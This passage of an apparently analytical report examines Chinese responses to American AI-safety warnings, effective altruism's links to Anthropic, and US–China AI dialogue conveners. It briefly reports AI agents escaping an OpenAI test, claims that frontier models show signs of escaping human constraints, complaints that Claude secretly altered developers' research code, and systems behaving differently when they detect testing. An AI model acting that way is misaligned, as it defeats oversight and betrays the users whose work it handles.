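Chinese critics focused on what Amodei wrote about China. He argued that a Chinese lead in AI "would pose grave danger", and he supported continued export controls on advanced chips. He also wanted stronger measures against distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of another company's model. He said any slowdown in democracies should go only as far as their lead over China allowed, according to a Reuters report cited by Chen (2026) in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China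 risk fragmenting global governance*. Because Amodei argued for both safety and containment in the same essay, Chinese readers could easily connect the two.

On 14 September, a reporter asked the foreign ministry about Amodei's claim that a Chinese advantage would endanger American security. The spokesman, Guo Jiakun, answered that all parties should promote AI "for good and for all" and that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only harm efforts to govern it. *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) later described the ministry as dismissing the proposals as a way to preserve American supremacy. That goes beyond the words Chen quotes. Guo objected to the confrontational tone and did not deny that advanced AI is dangerous.

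Global Times, a Party-owned newspaper, went much further on 18 September. *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) reported that the newspaper's "investigation" had found a motive other than safety, which was to maintain market dominance. Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a technology research institute in Beijing, told the reporters that the leading companies wanted to turn a temporary technical lead into lasting barriers for others. Liang Huaixin of the University of International Business and Economics said the companies' demands showed a desire to "consolidate technological hegemony".

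The reporters' main evidence was that the companies were not slowing down. Anthropic had recently made computing deals worth tens of billions of dollars and was preparing an enormous share offering. Amodei's essay appeared the day after the plans for the offering became public. OpenAI had released a new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, days before Altman endorsed the slowdown. The reporters also quoted David Sacks, a former White House AI official, who called the proposal "a regulatory capture", meaning an industry shaping regulation to protect itself.

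This evidence is a reason to doubt the companies' motives, but it does not settle whether their warnings are true, because a company can profit from a rule that is also necessary. Global Times accepted that AI raises "legitimate safety concerns" that need global discussion. It also argued that a company that believed in a slowdown would slow down, and by 30 November there was some new evidence that two companies had. Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had delayed training its next frontier model by at least six weeks, partly to fix security problems. Altman wrote that OpenAI had also slowed down, at "a real competitive cost", as Faisal reports. Six weeks is a short delay, but it makes the charge of simple hypocrisy harder to defend.

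Another Chinese criticism was almost the opposite, that Washington did not take the dangers seriously enough. Donald Trump had compared critics of AI to "very negative forces", and the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, had said that Congress would not lead on regulating AI safety. Xin Qiang, an America specialist at Fudan University, told Chen that the United States was focused on containing China, and that safety and long-term risks were "in danger of being pushed aside". Xin wanted more attention to safety but did not want rules that would lock in one country's advantage.

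The minister of state security, Chen Yixin, also published an article on AI that month, in the magazine *China Cyberspace*. Judging by Hengesbaugh's account in *Why runaway AI development does not serve China's interests*, it is mainly about controlling AI inside China. Chen began with the technology's benefits, then called for a "comprehensive security barrier". He wanted faster legislation on AI and full enforcement of the existing Cybersecurity Law and Counter-Espionage Law. The Counter-Espionage Law is also the one that let Zhang escape prosecution. Chen's call to enforce it suggests that the security services see AI partly as a matter of secrecy, which could make Chinese experts more careful about discussing it with foreigners. The passages Hengesbaugh describes contain no attack on American warnings or foreign nonprofits.

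### Gao Wen's answer in Hong Kong

Senior Chinese scientists joined the debate on 2 December, at a forum on AI cooperation and governance in Hong Kong. Gao Wen, who directs Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national committee that advises on AI strategy, said that "development is paramount" and that China should not hold AI back "because of one concern or another". Faisal, who relies on a South China Morning Post report, presents the remarks as a direct response to the essays that Amodei and Altman had published two days earlier.

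Gao would still restrict systems that can exceed their original design or change their own objectives without human instruction. This is close to the danger that scientists at SAIF's Shanghai meeting discussed as misalignment. Unlike the American companies, which want to slow frontier AI development as a whole, he wants to restrict particular dangerous systems.

Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute on AI strategy, objected to letting a few company chiefs set the pace and thought evidence and the market should decide it. He suggested that the AI industry could learn from civil aviation, where strict safety rules have not stopped technical progress. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who moderated the panel, was more worried, and warned that leading companies might not know in advance when a model would exceed the limits they had set for it. The speakers were scientists and academics, although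 Kanchwala (2026) calls them "Chinese leaders" in *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*. Gao advises the government but does not speak for it.

The Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, Tsinghua and the National University of Singapore hosted the forum. A vice-provost from Singapore said that close ties between universities help to build trust, according to the Xinhua report *专家学者汇聚香港共商AI全球治理* (Xie, 2026). Hong Kong's justice secretary, Paul Lam, promoted the city as a platform for dialogue between mainland China and the rest of the world. Neither speaker criticised American conveners, but the event shows that Chinese institutions can hold an international discussion of AI risk without an American nonprofit, so those who distrust such nonprofits have an alternative.

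### From companies to nonprofits

Guo, Gao and the analysts in Global Times were responding to companies, their executives and the American government. They did not accuse SAIF, Brookings, Carnegie or any other nonprofit of serving those interests. One of the analysts, Liu Dian of Fudan University, said that third-party audits and stricter testing would hurt newcomers more than established companies. Nonprofits do some of that testing, but Liu objected to the cost of compliance, not to the testers.

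Di's magazine article is a small piece of evidence in the other direction. It draws on a report by METR, an American organisation that evaluates advanced models, and introduces METR as a "third-party nonprofit". Di does not question METR's motives or funding when using its account of AI agents that escaped from an OpenAI test. METR does not convene diplomatic talks, and one journalist cannot speak for the Chinese state, but the article shows that a mainland magazine could report American warnings at length that September without treating a nonprofit as an arm of the companies.

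A critic trying to connect the nonprofits to Washington could point out that Open Philanthropy has funded both dialogue and competition with China. This would be a variant of the "white gloves" argument, with a donor rather than a government behind the nonprofits.

### Belief in the danger

Chinese officials can distrust American warnings and still believe that the danger is real. The strongest example is *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, an essay on the practical problems of governing AI worldwide, which the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published on 16 November. Qing Yuan (2026) wrote in it that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion", a period of very rapid improvement, AI might develop goals that differ from what humans expect and could even threaten human survival. This view is remarkably close to that of Coxon and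 Amodei.

Qing Yuan also accuses "certain countries" of turning AI into a security issue and a political tool. In this account, they repeatedly impose export controls, bypass the United Nations to form club-like "small circles", and ignore what developing countries need. Qing Yuan argues that this makes the major powers trust each other less and makes it harder for them to cooperate on military AI and joint risk assessment. On this view, the danger is a reason to cooperate, and American policy is the main obstacle.

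Qing Yuan's essay doesn't mention private conveners, but two of its complaints could apply to them. A suspicious reader might see an invitation-only meeting run by an American nonprofit as another small circle. Qing Yuan also regrets that the United Nations, regional bodies, summits and industry alliances all run their own poorly coordinated dialogues, and a private dialogue would add one more. But Qing Yuan calls for long-term dialogue on autonomous weapons and more joint work on standards, and leaves room for other channels while preferring the United Nations and the new World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai.

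On 27 November *Qiushi*'s website published an extract, *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), which kept the warning about human survival but left out the passage on export controls and small circles. The editors apparently thought the description of the risks was worth reading without the accusation against Washington.

Chinese officials had been preparing for some of the same dangers before Anthropic's researchers raised the alarm, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Beijing's AI safety framework warns that the technology may show a self-accelerating trend (Thorbecke, *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, 2026). Chinese opinion varies, though. Lily Kuo suggests in The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) that Beijing could respond to a rogue AI by pulling the plug, shutting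 down the internet and arresting those responsible. The title of Di's magazine article, however, says that pulling the plug would be no use.

Some of the disagreement may have little to do with suspicion. Matt Sheehan of Carnegie told Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, that Americans have long judged each new development by whether it brings artificial general intelligence closer. He thinks Chinese leaders look at new evidence "without the conclusion in mind" and treat AI mainly as a tool for improving many industries. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, a Washington think tank, sees Chinese laboratories as "fast followers" that expect to borrow from American work on safety. Either view would make a slowdown less attractive in Beijing even if nobody there doubted Amodei's sincerity. However, both men are American, and Sheehan works for an institution that convenes talks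 with China.

### An American-funded foundation under Chinese supervision

A nonprofit can take American money and still be welcome in China. The Ford Foundation has had an office in Beijing since 1988. The Energy Foundation, a grantmaker based in San Francisco, started a clean energy programme in China in 1999 with the Packard Foundation, which now supports SAIF's dialogues. Today the organisation is called Energy Foundation China. It remains an American charity funded mostly by Western foundations, but its work and most of its staff are in China.

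The foundation operates in China under the overseas NGO law, supervised by the National Development and Reform Commission. The commission is China's main economic planning agency, and the law gives it a say over the foundation's annual plans. The foundation also chose as its president Zou Ji, a former deputy head of a state centre on climate strategy. Beijing let an American-funded body finance research on Chinese policy for decades, while keeping a state agency able to watch it. This is good evidence that the Chinese state does not reject all foreign philanthropy, but weaker evidence of trust, since governments use supervision when they do not want to rely on trust.

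The arrangement has drawn criticism in Washington. At a Senate hearing in June 2025, the Texas Republican Ted Cruz accused the Chinese Communist Party of using climate activism to weaken American energy production. He named Energy Foundation China as one channel because it has given grants to American environmental groups. His accusation reverses the "white gloves" charge by casting an American charity as Beijing's go-between. The Chinese supervision and Zou's earlier career are documented, but they don't show that Beijing chose the grants to American groups.

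An AI convener that accepted similar supervision could face the same accusation at home, and its subject would make its position in China harder too. Chinese planners wanted clean energy, which involved few military secrets. Qing Yuan recommends that countries begin cooperating on AI with low-sensitivity subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. American conveners have mostly chosen nuclear command, autonomous weapons and the loss of human control.

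## Do ties to effective altruism count against a convener in China?

Ties to effective altruism could hurt a convener in China if people there find the movement's ideas foreign or insincere, associate it with American AI companies they dislike, or believe its donors also fund efforts to contain China. Chinese writers now often link the movement to Anthropic, some with open contempt. But there is no public record of a Chinese institution turning a convener away because of its ties to the movement.

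### A "toxic brand"

One person wrote bluntly about the movement's reputation in two 2023 posts on LessWrong, an American web forum about rationality and AI risk. The second, *AI Safety in China*, which refers to China as "we", calls EA "a toxic brand". The author blames the idea of altruism itself rather than any particular doctrine. The author also guessed that only 10 to 20 people in China had jobs in AI safety, most of them expatriates and most of them effective altruists, and advised the field to dissociate itself from the movement.

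The posts draw on the personal experience of their author, who had worked at small companies, completed one semester of graduate study and hoped to move into AI safety. When the author raised AI risk with colleagues, they seldom denied it. They usually called it interesting and said they might change jobs if a company working on the problem paid well. They were embarrassed to volunteer and saw a good salary as a sign that the work was worth something. The author also complained that some EA employers hire only people who promise never to work on making AI more powerful, a condition that Chinese researchers find repugnant.

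On this evidence, the objection is to EA's moral language and hiring habits. The author thought AI safety itself seemed less weird in China than in the West.

Other readers disagreed about both the claim and its cause. One suggested that many Chinese families remember being cheated by people who claimed to serve the public good. Another complained that the first post cited almost nothing, not even a Chinese newspaper. A third thought the language barrier explained most of the lack of interest in AI safety, and expected Chinese audiences to be about as receptive as Western ones once someone presented the arguments competently. The author promised a later post on altruism with "a lot of citations".

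The most useful reply came from a Chinese reader who had not lived in China since 2015 but knew many young people there who admired altruism. The well-known magazine *Sanlian Lifeweek* (三联生活周刊) had recently interviewed this reader about AI safety. The interview received more than 100,000 views on WeChat, China's main messaging and publishing app, and all the comments were positive. A few people then told the reader they were interested in EA or AI safety. This is better evidence than an impression of colleagues, but the interview was about AI safety, not EA, and WeChat publishers can choose which comments to display.

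These are two people's experiences from 2023, and they concern recruitment more than diplomacy. Persuading young engineers to change careers requires making the cause attractive, while a convener only has to persuade established scientists to attend a meeting, and they can discuss the loss of control over AI without any opinion on effective altruism. One commenter mentioned that prominent Chinese figures had just signed a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI. They evidently did not mind that an American nonprofit, the Center for AI Safety, had organised it.

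### Anthropic and the movement behind it

Many Chinese technologists now detest Anthropic. On 13 September 2026 Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, wrote on his personal blog that Anthropic controlling the most advanced AI would be as serious as Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. The post went viral, and Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* in the newsletter ChinaTalk, found the responses overwhelmingly supportive. Some commenters called Anthropic "techno-fascist". Liu himself fears that a few companies will own the best AI and keep it for a tiny minority, and he stays at DeepSeek because it releases its models openly.

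Zhang traces the earnestness of American talk about AI partly to effective altruism and thinks Chinese observers underestimate how sincere that talk is. At a conference in Seoul, she told a Chinese attendee who had spent years around AI researchers that Amodei believes in liberal democracy and so wants democracies to dominate a technology this powerful. The man found the explanation almost too simple to believe. Zhang says political analysts in Beijing prefer to study balance sheets and polls. If she is right, they will be more interested in a convener's accounts than in its donors' philosophy.

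Chinese writers have made the connection with EA themselves, however, and one of them changed tone dramatically within a year. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of distilling its models while resisting the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted military use of them. Xinzhi Observatory (心智观察所), a column of the nationalist news site Guancha, traced the position of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to effective altruism and longtermism, according to ChinaTalk's *China Reacts to Anthropic-DoW*. The column concluded that he feared powerful AI in anyone's hands and that his starting point was "not hostility toward any particular nation". This was close to a defence of him, while other Chinese outlets were comparing Anthropic to a thief crying thief.

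By November the column was publishing a series called "Exposing Anthropic". The third instalment, *了不起的盖茨比* (2026), or "The Great Gatsby", describes LessWrong as a modern cult and compares its Californian followers to a racist occult order in early twentieth-century Vienna. The comparison relies on resemblances such as communal living and members' belief that they are humanity's guardians, which are poor evidence of a shared ideology.

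The article's history of money and friendships is more substantial, and starts with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell. Amodei discovered GiveWell's blog in 2008, donated $10,000 through the charity in 2009, and later shared a house in San Francisco with Karnofsky. Cari Tuna joined GiveWell's board in 2011, and Amodei was an informal scientific adviser to the project that became Open Philanthropy. Jaan Tallinn, whose name the article tells readers to remember, later led Anthropic's first major funding round, worth $124 million.

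Xinzhi Observatory also acknowledges disagreements among effective altruists. It places the young Karnofsky and Amodei in the movement's mainstream, which focused mostly on causes such as public health in Africa. In 2012 Karnofsky published a long criticism of the Singularity Institute, a group that warned of AI catastrophe, and thanked Amodei for comments on the draft.

Several other Chinese articles connected Anthropic with EA that autumn, as the company prepared to sell shares to the public.

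- In October, Huxiu's *禁止虐待Claude* (2026), about Anthropic's ban on abusing its model Claude, described an experiment in which Claude gave away $4,000. It chose AI safety, animal welfare and global poverty, which are also the favourite causes of the company's EA circle.
- In November the podcast Silicon Valley 101 devoted the first part of *AI安全背后的哲学思想，有效利他主义如何影响硅谷？* (2026) to the philosophy behind AI safety and EA's influence on Silicon Valley.
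- Later that month, Huxiu's *Claude现在是赛博田柯宇* (2026) reported developers' complaints that Claude had secretly altered their research code. It accused Anthropic of invoking the welfare of humanity to excuse itself from ordinary rules, and turned 有效利他 ("effective altruism") into 有效排他 ("effective exclusion") by changing one character.

These articles come from a commercial technology site, a podcast and a nationalist column. State newspapers have preferred other explanations. In June, Science and Technology Daily's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026) responded to a policy paper in which Anthropic urged Washington to slow China's AI development. In Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), the telecoms commentator Xiang Ligang blamed commercial interests during the September slowdown dispute. Beijing Daily's *瞄准中国AI*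 (2026) put Anthropic's head, Amodei, among America's "tech right", although Donald Trump had called the company "radical left".

Hostility to Anthropic has not automatically extended to nonprofits. On 30 August, Yuyuan Tantian (2026), the account linked to China's state broadcaster, asked how a company convinced it was saving humanity had come to represent "overreach, surveillance, and hegemony". Its friendly post about Track II talks came less than two months later, so the account evidently distinguishes between an American company and a go-between.

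That distinction could become harder to maintain. The names in Xinzhi Observatory's article lead to SAIF's two largest known donors, Open Philanthropy and Tallinn. The Carnegie Endowment has a connection too. Its website carries a biography of Karnofsky, which mentions that he is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, who is Dario's sister. *十年仇怨与一生的死敌* (2026), another Chinese history of Anthropic, reports that the couple married in 2017 and that more than half of the company's founding team had lived in the San Francisco house.

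None of these ties gives Anthropic a say in a dialogue, but its employees may soon become important donors. All seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth, and Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* predicts that much of the new money will reach nonprofits close to EA. If SAIF or another convener accepted some of it, a Chinese critic could cite those donations to link the dialogue to the company, without relying on shared ties to EA.

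### Does the same money pay for dialogue and containment?

The American socialist magazine *Jacobin* has twice argued that effective altruists helped turn American policy against China. Jacob Davis wrote in May 2023 that longtermists had been key players in President Biden's decision to restrict chip exports the previous October, according to *Longtermists are pushing a new cold war with China*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. He counted Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, among them. In February 2024 Jacobin's *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* returned to the subject with an argument that runs as follows:

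1. Open Philanthropy funded CSET, the Georgetown research centre, which shares the outlook of effective altruism.
2. People at CSET spoke and wrote extensively about using export rules to hold back China's progress in AI.
3. Some of them moved into senior White House positions from which they could shape such rules.
4. The export controls of October 2022 bear every sign of CSET's direction.
5. Effective altruists have therefore escalated economic hostility towards China by treating AI as an arms race.

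The first two steps are well supported, since Open Philanthropy published its grants and CSET published its recommendations. The third shows that former CSET staff could have influenced the controls. The fourth is much weaker, because a president who already wants export controls will naturally hire people who know how to design them.

Export controls also had many supporters outside effective altruism. National security hawks tend to favour them, as the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* points out. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* names CSET and the think tank RAND, both funded by Open Philanthropy, among the groups that appear to have shaped the Biden administration's thinking, but it also names Schmidt and his organisation, the Special Competitive Studies Project. CSET probably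 had real influence, but it is unclear whether the controls would have been much different without it.

The last step attributes one centre's work to a whole movement. Some effective altruists accepted part of the criticism, and the forum post said that the movement wants both safer AI and no conflict between great powers, which may be incompatible. Others remembered CSET as opposing escalation, because its early research showed that China was further behind in AI than Washington believed. Both descriptions of CSET can be accurate, since an analyst can think that China is behind and also want to keep it behind.

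American critics on the right make the opposite charge. Erwin's commentary *'Effective Altruists' Want China To Win The AI Race* compares effective altruists to Cold War campaigners who wanted the West to give up its nuclear weapons. Both charges are exaggerated, but a movement accused of both probably has no single China policy.

*Jacobin*'s argument is about chips. To turn it into an objection to conveners, a critic has to add that dialogue serves the same purpose as containment. A careful critic could argue this from effects alone, without showing that donors coordinate the two. Export controls limit the computing power available to China, while Chinese scientists in dialogues are asked to endorse limits on dangerous systems. Together, these could leave China with fewer chips and more rules.

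This argument has some force, but the IDAIS statements call for limits on developers everywhere, including American ones. A red line also binds whoever reaches it first, which at present would probably be an American company. The argument would be stronger if a convener asked China to accept limits while defending the chip controls, as Amodei did in September. Nothing in SAIF's public record suggests that it has done this.

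Chinese statements of the money argument are hard to find. The closest is Xinzhi Observatory's earlier and gentler commentary, which connects EA to containment through ideas rather than money. In that account, Anthropic worries about the spread of powerful AI because it believes the technology is inherently dangerous, and so, "objectively speaking", it joins America's campaign of technological competition with China. The same reasoning could apply to a nonprofit that shares the belief. But the column was about a company that had publicly accused Chinese laboratories, and it drew no conclusion about dialogues.

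### How Chinese technology media treat Western warnings

In *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse*, an article for the magazine AI Frontiers, Duff (2026) found that Western writing on AI catastrophe does well in China. He collected 61 mainland Chinese sources on four Western essays that predict superintelligent AI within a few years. His finding suggests that Chinese audiences don't reject ideas because of the circles they came from.

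| Essay | Main subject | Chinese sources | Likely readership in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Situational Awareness" | Keeping America's lead through a Manhattan Project for AI | 13 | Hundreds of thousands |
| "Superintelligence Strategy" | States deterring one another from building superintelligence | 6 | Hundreds of thousands |
| "AI 2027" | A US–China race to superintelligence | Over 20 | Over 1 million |
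| "The Adolescence of Technology" | Amodei's account of the risks and how to defend against them | Over 20 | Over 1 million |

In 85 per cent of the sources, the writer took no position on the essay Amodei published in January 2026. Duff describes the general pattern as serious and sympathetic. The day after publication, AI Era (新智元), a WeChat account with millions of followers, summarised the essay faithfully and called Amodei "gentle and elegant". On Zhihu, a popular question-and-answer site, one user compared humanity to passengers discussing dinner in a car already going over a cliff. Threads there about the essay drew nearly 280,000 views.

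But many of these readers saw an edited version. Only 43 per cent of the sources mentioned competition between the United States and China, a central theme of all four essays. The figure was 60 per cent for "AI 2027" and 18 per cent for Amodei's essay. Wall Street News (华尔街见闻), a Chinese financial news provider, translated almost all of Amodei's text but left out the paragraph that singled out the Communist Party as a threat. A headhunting firm's translation changed "CCP" to "large state entities", and AI Era's timeline of "AI 2027" omitted everything about China.

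Duff attributes the cuts mainly to editors' own choices, since the original essays are freely available in China and some sources discuss the passages openly. Editors may have been protecting themselves, or may have thought their readers cared more about technology than geopolitics. The January coverage that described Amodei as "gentle and elegant" often left out his views on China. In September the coverage focused on those views and became far more hostile.

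The study therefore supports a narrower conclusion than its title suggests, which is that Chinese technology writers do not reject a warning about AI merely because it is Western. They seem to notice hostility to China much more than intellectual background. Duff did not measure attitudes to EA or to conveners, and a source that takes no position on an essay has not endorsed it. He did the research during a fellowship at GovAI, where several of SAIF's staff had also worked, and people in these professional circles would like his suggestion that Western safety writers have more influence in China than they realise to be true.

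His sources are also mostly written by and for people interested in technology, but Lily Kuo reports in The Straits Times that for many in the wider public, warnings of an AI apocalypse "feel remote and distinctly Western". Duff thinks that technically literate Chinese participants in Track II talks will already know the main arguments about advanced AI. That seems right for the scientists who attend IDAIS, but the officials who approve their travel may think more like the public Kuo describes.

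### The movement or the country?

Most Chinese complaints about Anthropic do not depend on its founders' ties to effective altruism. The company has barred Chinese-controlled businesses from its services, lobbied for export controls and accused Chinese laboratories of theft. Liu Shengyu also distrusts OpenAI, a rival run by people who fell out with the Amodeis. He dislikes Anthropic more, but its record on China is enough to explain the difference.

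Chinese scientists joined SAIF's meetings as recently as 2025 despite its close ties to EA. Tsinghua CISS has likewise kept working with Brookings, which has almost no EA money. If ties to EA strongly deterred Chinese participants, SAIF should have struggled more visibly to attract them. The comparison is rough, because the prominence of SAIF's scientists may have outweighed any doubts about its donors, and some Chinese participants may have known little about EA.

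Chinese scientists could now easily learn about a convener's ties to effective altruism. The detailed Chinese articles on Karnofsky, Tallinn and the house in San Francisco appeared in late 2026, more than a year after the Shanghai meeting, so the scientists' willingness to attend in 2025 may not predict how they would answer the next invitation.

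## How do Chinese scholars and institutions treat these conveners in practice?

Chinese scientists have signed SAIF's statements, and Chinese institutes have helped it hold a meeting. Tsinghua University still runs a dialogue with Brookings, but it no longer shares a research centre with either Brookings or Carnegie. No Chinese official is known to have commented publicly on who funds any of these organisations. Officials may not mind the funding, may never have looked into it, or may discuss it only in private, and their silence is equally consistent with each explanation.

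### Signatures and partners of the Safe AI Forum

IDAIS lists 17 people from mainland China who signed at least one of its first three statements.

| Meeting | All signatories | From mainland China | Names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | 20 | 4 | Andrew Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang, Zeng Yi, Zhang Hongjiang |
| Beijing, March 2024 | 25 | 13 | The four from Oxford, with Fu Ying, Xue Lan, Huang Tiejun, Wang Zhongyuan, Yang Yaodong, Li Hang, Zhang Peng, Tian Tian and Edward Tian |
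| Venice, September 2024 | 33 | 12 | The four from Oxford, with Fu Ying, Xue Lan, Wang Zhongyuan, Yang Yaodong, Tang Jie, He Tianxing, Lu Chaochao and Yang Chao |

The list for the fourth statement, from Shanghai in July 2025, is incomplete and marks only Fu Ying as a signatory. Yao and Xue Lan also attended the Shanghai meeting.

Eight of the 13 people who signed in Beijing signed again in Venice, including all four from Oxford. A repeat signature is stronger evidence of support than a first one, because the signatory has already seen how SAIF runs a meeting and how colleagues and superiors at home react to the result. The list omits anyone who attended but declined to sign, so it may overstate Chinese support.

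Several of the signatories are close to the state. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) report in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* that Xi Jinping sent Yao a public letter of praise, Xue advises the State Council (China's cabinet), and Zeng sits on a national committee on AI governance. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, leads Tsinghua CISS and has dealt with both SAIF and Brookings in that role. People in such positions have a lot to lose by associating with an organisation the authorities consider hostile. Their repeated participation suggests that nobody with power over them objected strongly to SAIF, at least until the summer of 2025.

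They also didn't avoid people with ties to effective altruism or to American AI companies. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who helped found the movement, also signed the Beijing statement. The Venice signatories included Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then Carnegie's president. But both meetings took place at least two years before the dispute over Anthropic's call for a slowdown.

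IDAIS names no Chinese partner for the Beijing meeting, which took place at a hotel beside the Summer Palace. It names two for the Shanghai meeting, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The Qi Zhi Institute's dean, Yao, had helped convene the dialogues from the beginning, so the institute's support is not an independent judgement of SAIF. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's support is more informative. Two of its researchers signed the Venice statement, and ten months later the laboratory became a partner and its director, Zhou Bowen, attended.

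Yao's role in IDAIS also makes it harder to infer Chinese researchers' views of SAIF from their attendance. He and Ya-Qin Zhang convened the Oxford meeting with Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. IDAIS describes SAIF as an organisation that supports the dialogues. A Chinese researcher may therefore see an invitation as coming from Yao, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, and give little thought to the American nonprofit that pays for the event. In that case, attendance would be evidence of trust in Yao.

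Chinese officials have met the participants twice. According to IDAIS, the scientists spent the second day of the Beijing meeting with senior officials and company heads and presented their proposed red lines, and the officials "expressed enthusiasm about the consensus statement". In Shanghai they again presented their statement to officials and executives. This is the organisers' own account, and it gives no names. A polite official would probably praise a statement that Yao and Fu Ying had signed, whoever had organised the meeting. Still, the second set of meetings suggests that the first had not caused SAIF serious trouble.

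### Brookings on stage and in the Chinese press

Brookings and Tsinghua CISS hold their AI dialogue twice a year. According to Brookings' *Our 2025 Year in Review* (2025), they met in Munich in mid-February and in Dubai in mid-November. That February, Brookings' China centre also hosted the two leaders of the House of Representatives committee on strategic competition with the Chinese Communist Party, who discussed how Congress could strengthen America's position against China. Ryan Hass, who takes part in the AI dialogue, was one of the hosts. Tsinghua CISS is unlikely to have seen Brookings as neutral in the rivalry, but it met Brookings again nine months later.

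The relationship has also become more visible. The two institutions at first deliberately kept their meetings private. In the summer of 2026, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua CISS sat beside R. David Edelman at a United Nations conference in Geneva on AI, security and ethics and discussed their joint work before an international audience. Hass called their appearance together "a powerful visual" in the Brookings podcast recorded there. He and Edelman discussed Edelman's remarks on stage but not Xiao's, so the podcast shows only that she was willing to be seen as a Brookings partner.

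Her own writing comes closer to an endorsement, at least of the method. In an essay that May she called a sweeping US–China framework on AI "unrealistic" and proposed narrow projects, according to the newsletter *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. One was a dialogue on terminology and ways of describing risk, which her centre had already tried with an American convener, Brookings, through their glossary. She presumably thought it had worked, since she was recommending it to governments.

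Hass admits that some meetings in the dialogue's seven years seemed to make no progress. Tsinghua CISS kept sending people after those meetings, presumably because it expected later ones to go better or valued the contact itself.

Chinese state media have been courteous to Brookings. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) covered a panel that Brookings held in Washington on 6 October. Kyle Chan, a fellow at Brookings' China centre, proposed "selective sharing", in which the United States and China would start with limited information about AI incidents and expand from there. Matt Sheehan of Carnegie suggested technical exchanges on how to test systems that behave differently when they recognise they are being tested. The newspaper introduced both men as experts and did not mention who funds their institutions.

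This courtesy does not show trust, because the same article was just as courteous to Anthropic, which other state newspapers had attacked only three weeks earlier. It quoted Anton Korinek, who leads economic research at the Anthropic Institute, on how to distribute the gains from AI, and did not mention the company's views on China. The reporter also had little reason to question anyone's motives. China Daily publishes in English, largely for foreign readers, and the article appeared two weeks after Xi's state visit to Washington, when Beijing wanted to promote the new official AI dialogue.

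The Asia Society, whose meetings have a Party department as the Chinese host, receives the warmest coverage. Global Times' *Third China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue held in Beijing* (2026), citing the state broadcaster, called the series "an important platform" and credited earlier meetings with concrete proposals on politics, trade and technology. This was also praise for the Party's own work. The report shows that the Party can accept an American nonprofit as a partner, but gives little idea of what the newspaper's editors would think of a meeting that Americans ran alone.

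### The joint centres at Tsinghua

Chinese universities once offered American think tanks more than dialogues. The Brookings-Tsinghua Center for Public Policy operated in Beijing as a partnership between the two institutions from October 2006 until October 2020, according to Brookings' *About the China Center*. Since 1 October 2020, Brookings has instead had a "limited partnership" with Tsinghua's School of Public Policy and Management for jointly organised dialogues, meetings and events, according to a note on a news release by Brookings (2015).

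The AI dialogue began in October 2019, a year before the centre closed, and is with a different part of the university. Tsinghua and Brookings therefore ended their most ambitious joint project but kept one that involved two meetings a year, usually in a third country. Unlike a dialogue in Munich, a centre in Beijing needs staff, premises and permission to publish research about China, and each of these can cause trouble for the host university.

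Carnegie's centre began similarly. When the Carnegie Endowment launched the Carnegie–Tsinghua Center for Global Policy in 2010, it planned an advisory council of Chinese leaders from policy, business and universities. Paul Haenle, a former American official, set up the centre and ran it. The Carnegie Endowment's *2022 Annual Report* (2022) describes him as running "Carnegie China", without Tsinghua in the name. He established its Singapore centre in 2023. His successor, Damien Ma, is also based in Singapore, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Damien Ma Joins Carnegie China as Director* (2025).

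Neither institution is known to have explained publicly why its joint centre ended, and Carnegie has not said why it chose Singapore. Plausible reasons include worsening relations between China and the United States, China's nearly closed borders during the pandemic, and its law on foreign nonprofits, which had made it harder to run an office there. Carnegie may also have wanted to be in Singapore for its regional work, since Carnegie China says it especially highlights Southeast Asian perspectives and most of its listed scholars study the region. Any of these reasons could have been decisive, and it is unclear whether Tsinghua or the Americans first sought to end the partnerships.

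Carnegie wrote in its 2022 report that the Kremlin had ordered it to close its Moscow centre that April, after more than 28 years, but it made no such complaint about Beijing. This is weak evidence that China issued no formal order, since Carnegie was willing to criticise a government that had expelled it. But Carnegie also had a reason to be discreet about China, because it still had work to protect there and had none left in Moscow.

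Carnegie still operates partly in China. The Carnegie Endowment's *Global Locations* lists Carnegie China's activities in both Singapore and Beijing. Michael Pettis, one of its economists, is a professor at Peking University, and Haenle was still an adjunct professor at Tsinghua after moving to Singapore, according to the Milken Institute's *Paul Haenle*. Tong Zhao, its nuclear specialist, has moved from Beijing to Washington. Carnegie China also runs a regular Track II series on general relations between the two countries with the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies, a Chinese think tank.

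The history of both centres suggests that Chinese institutions became less willing or less able to house American think tanks, but still wanted to talk to them. It does not show that donors played any part in this change, since Brookings and Carnegie already relied on American philanthropy when Tsinghua welcomed them.

### Access to Washington

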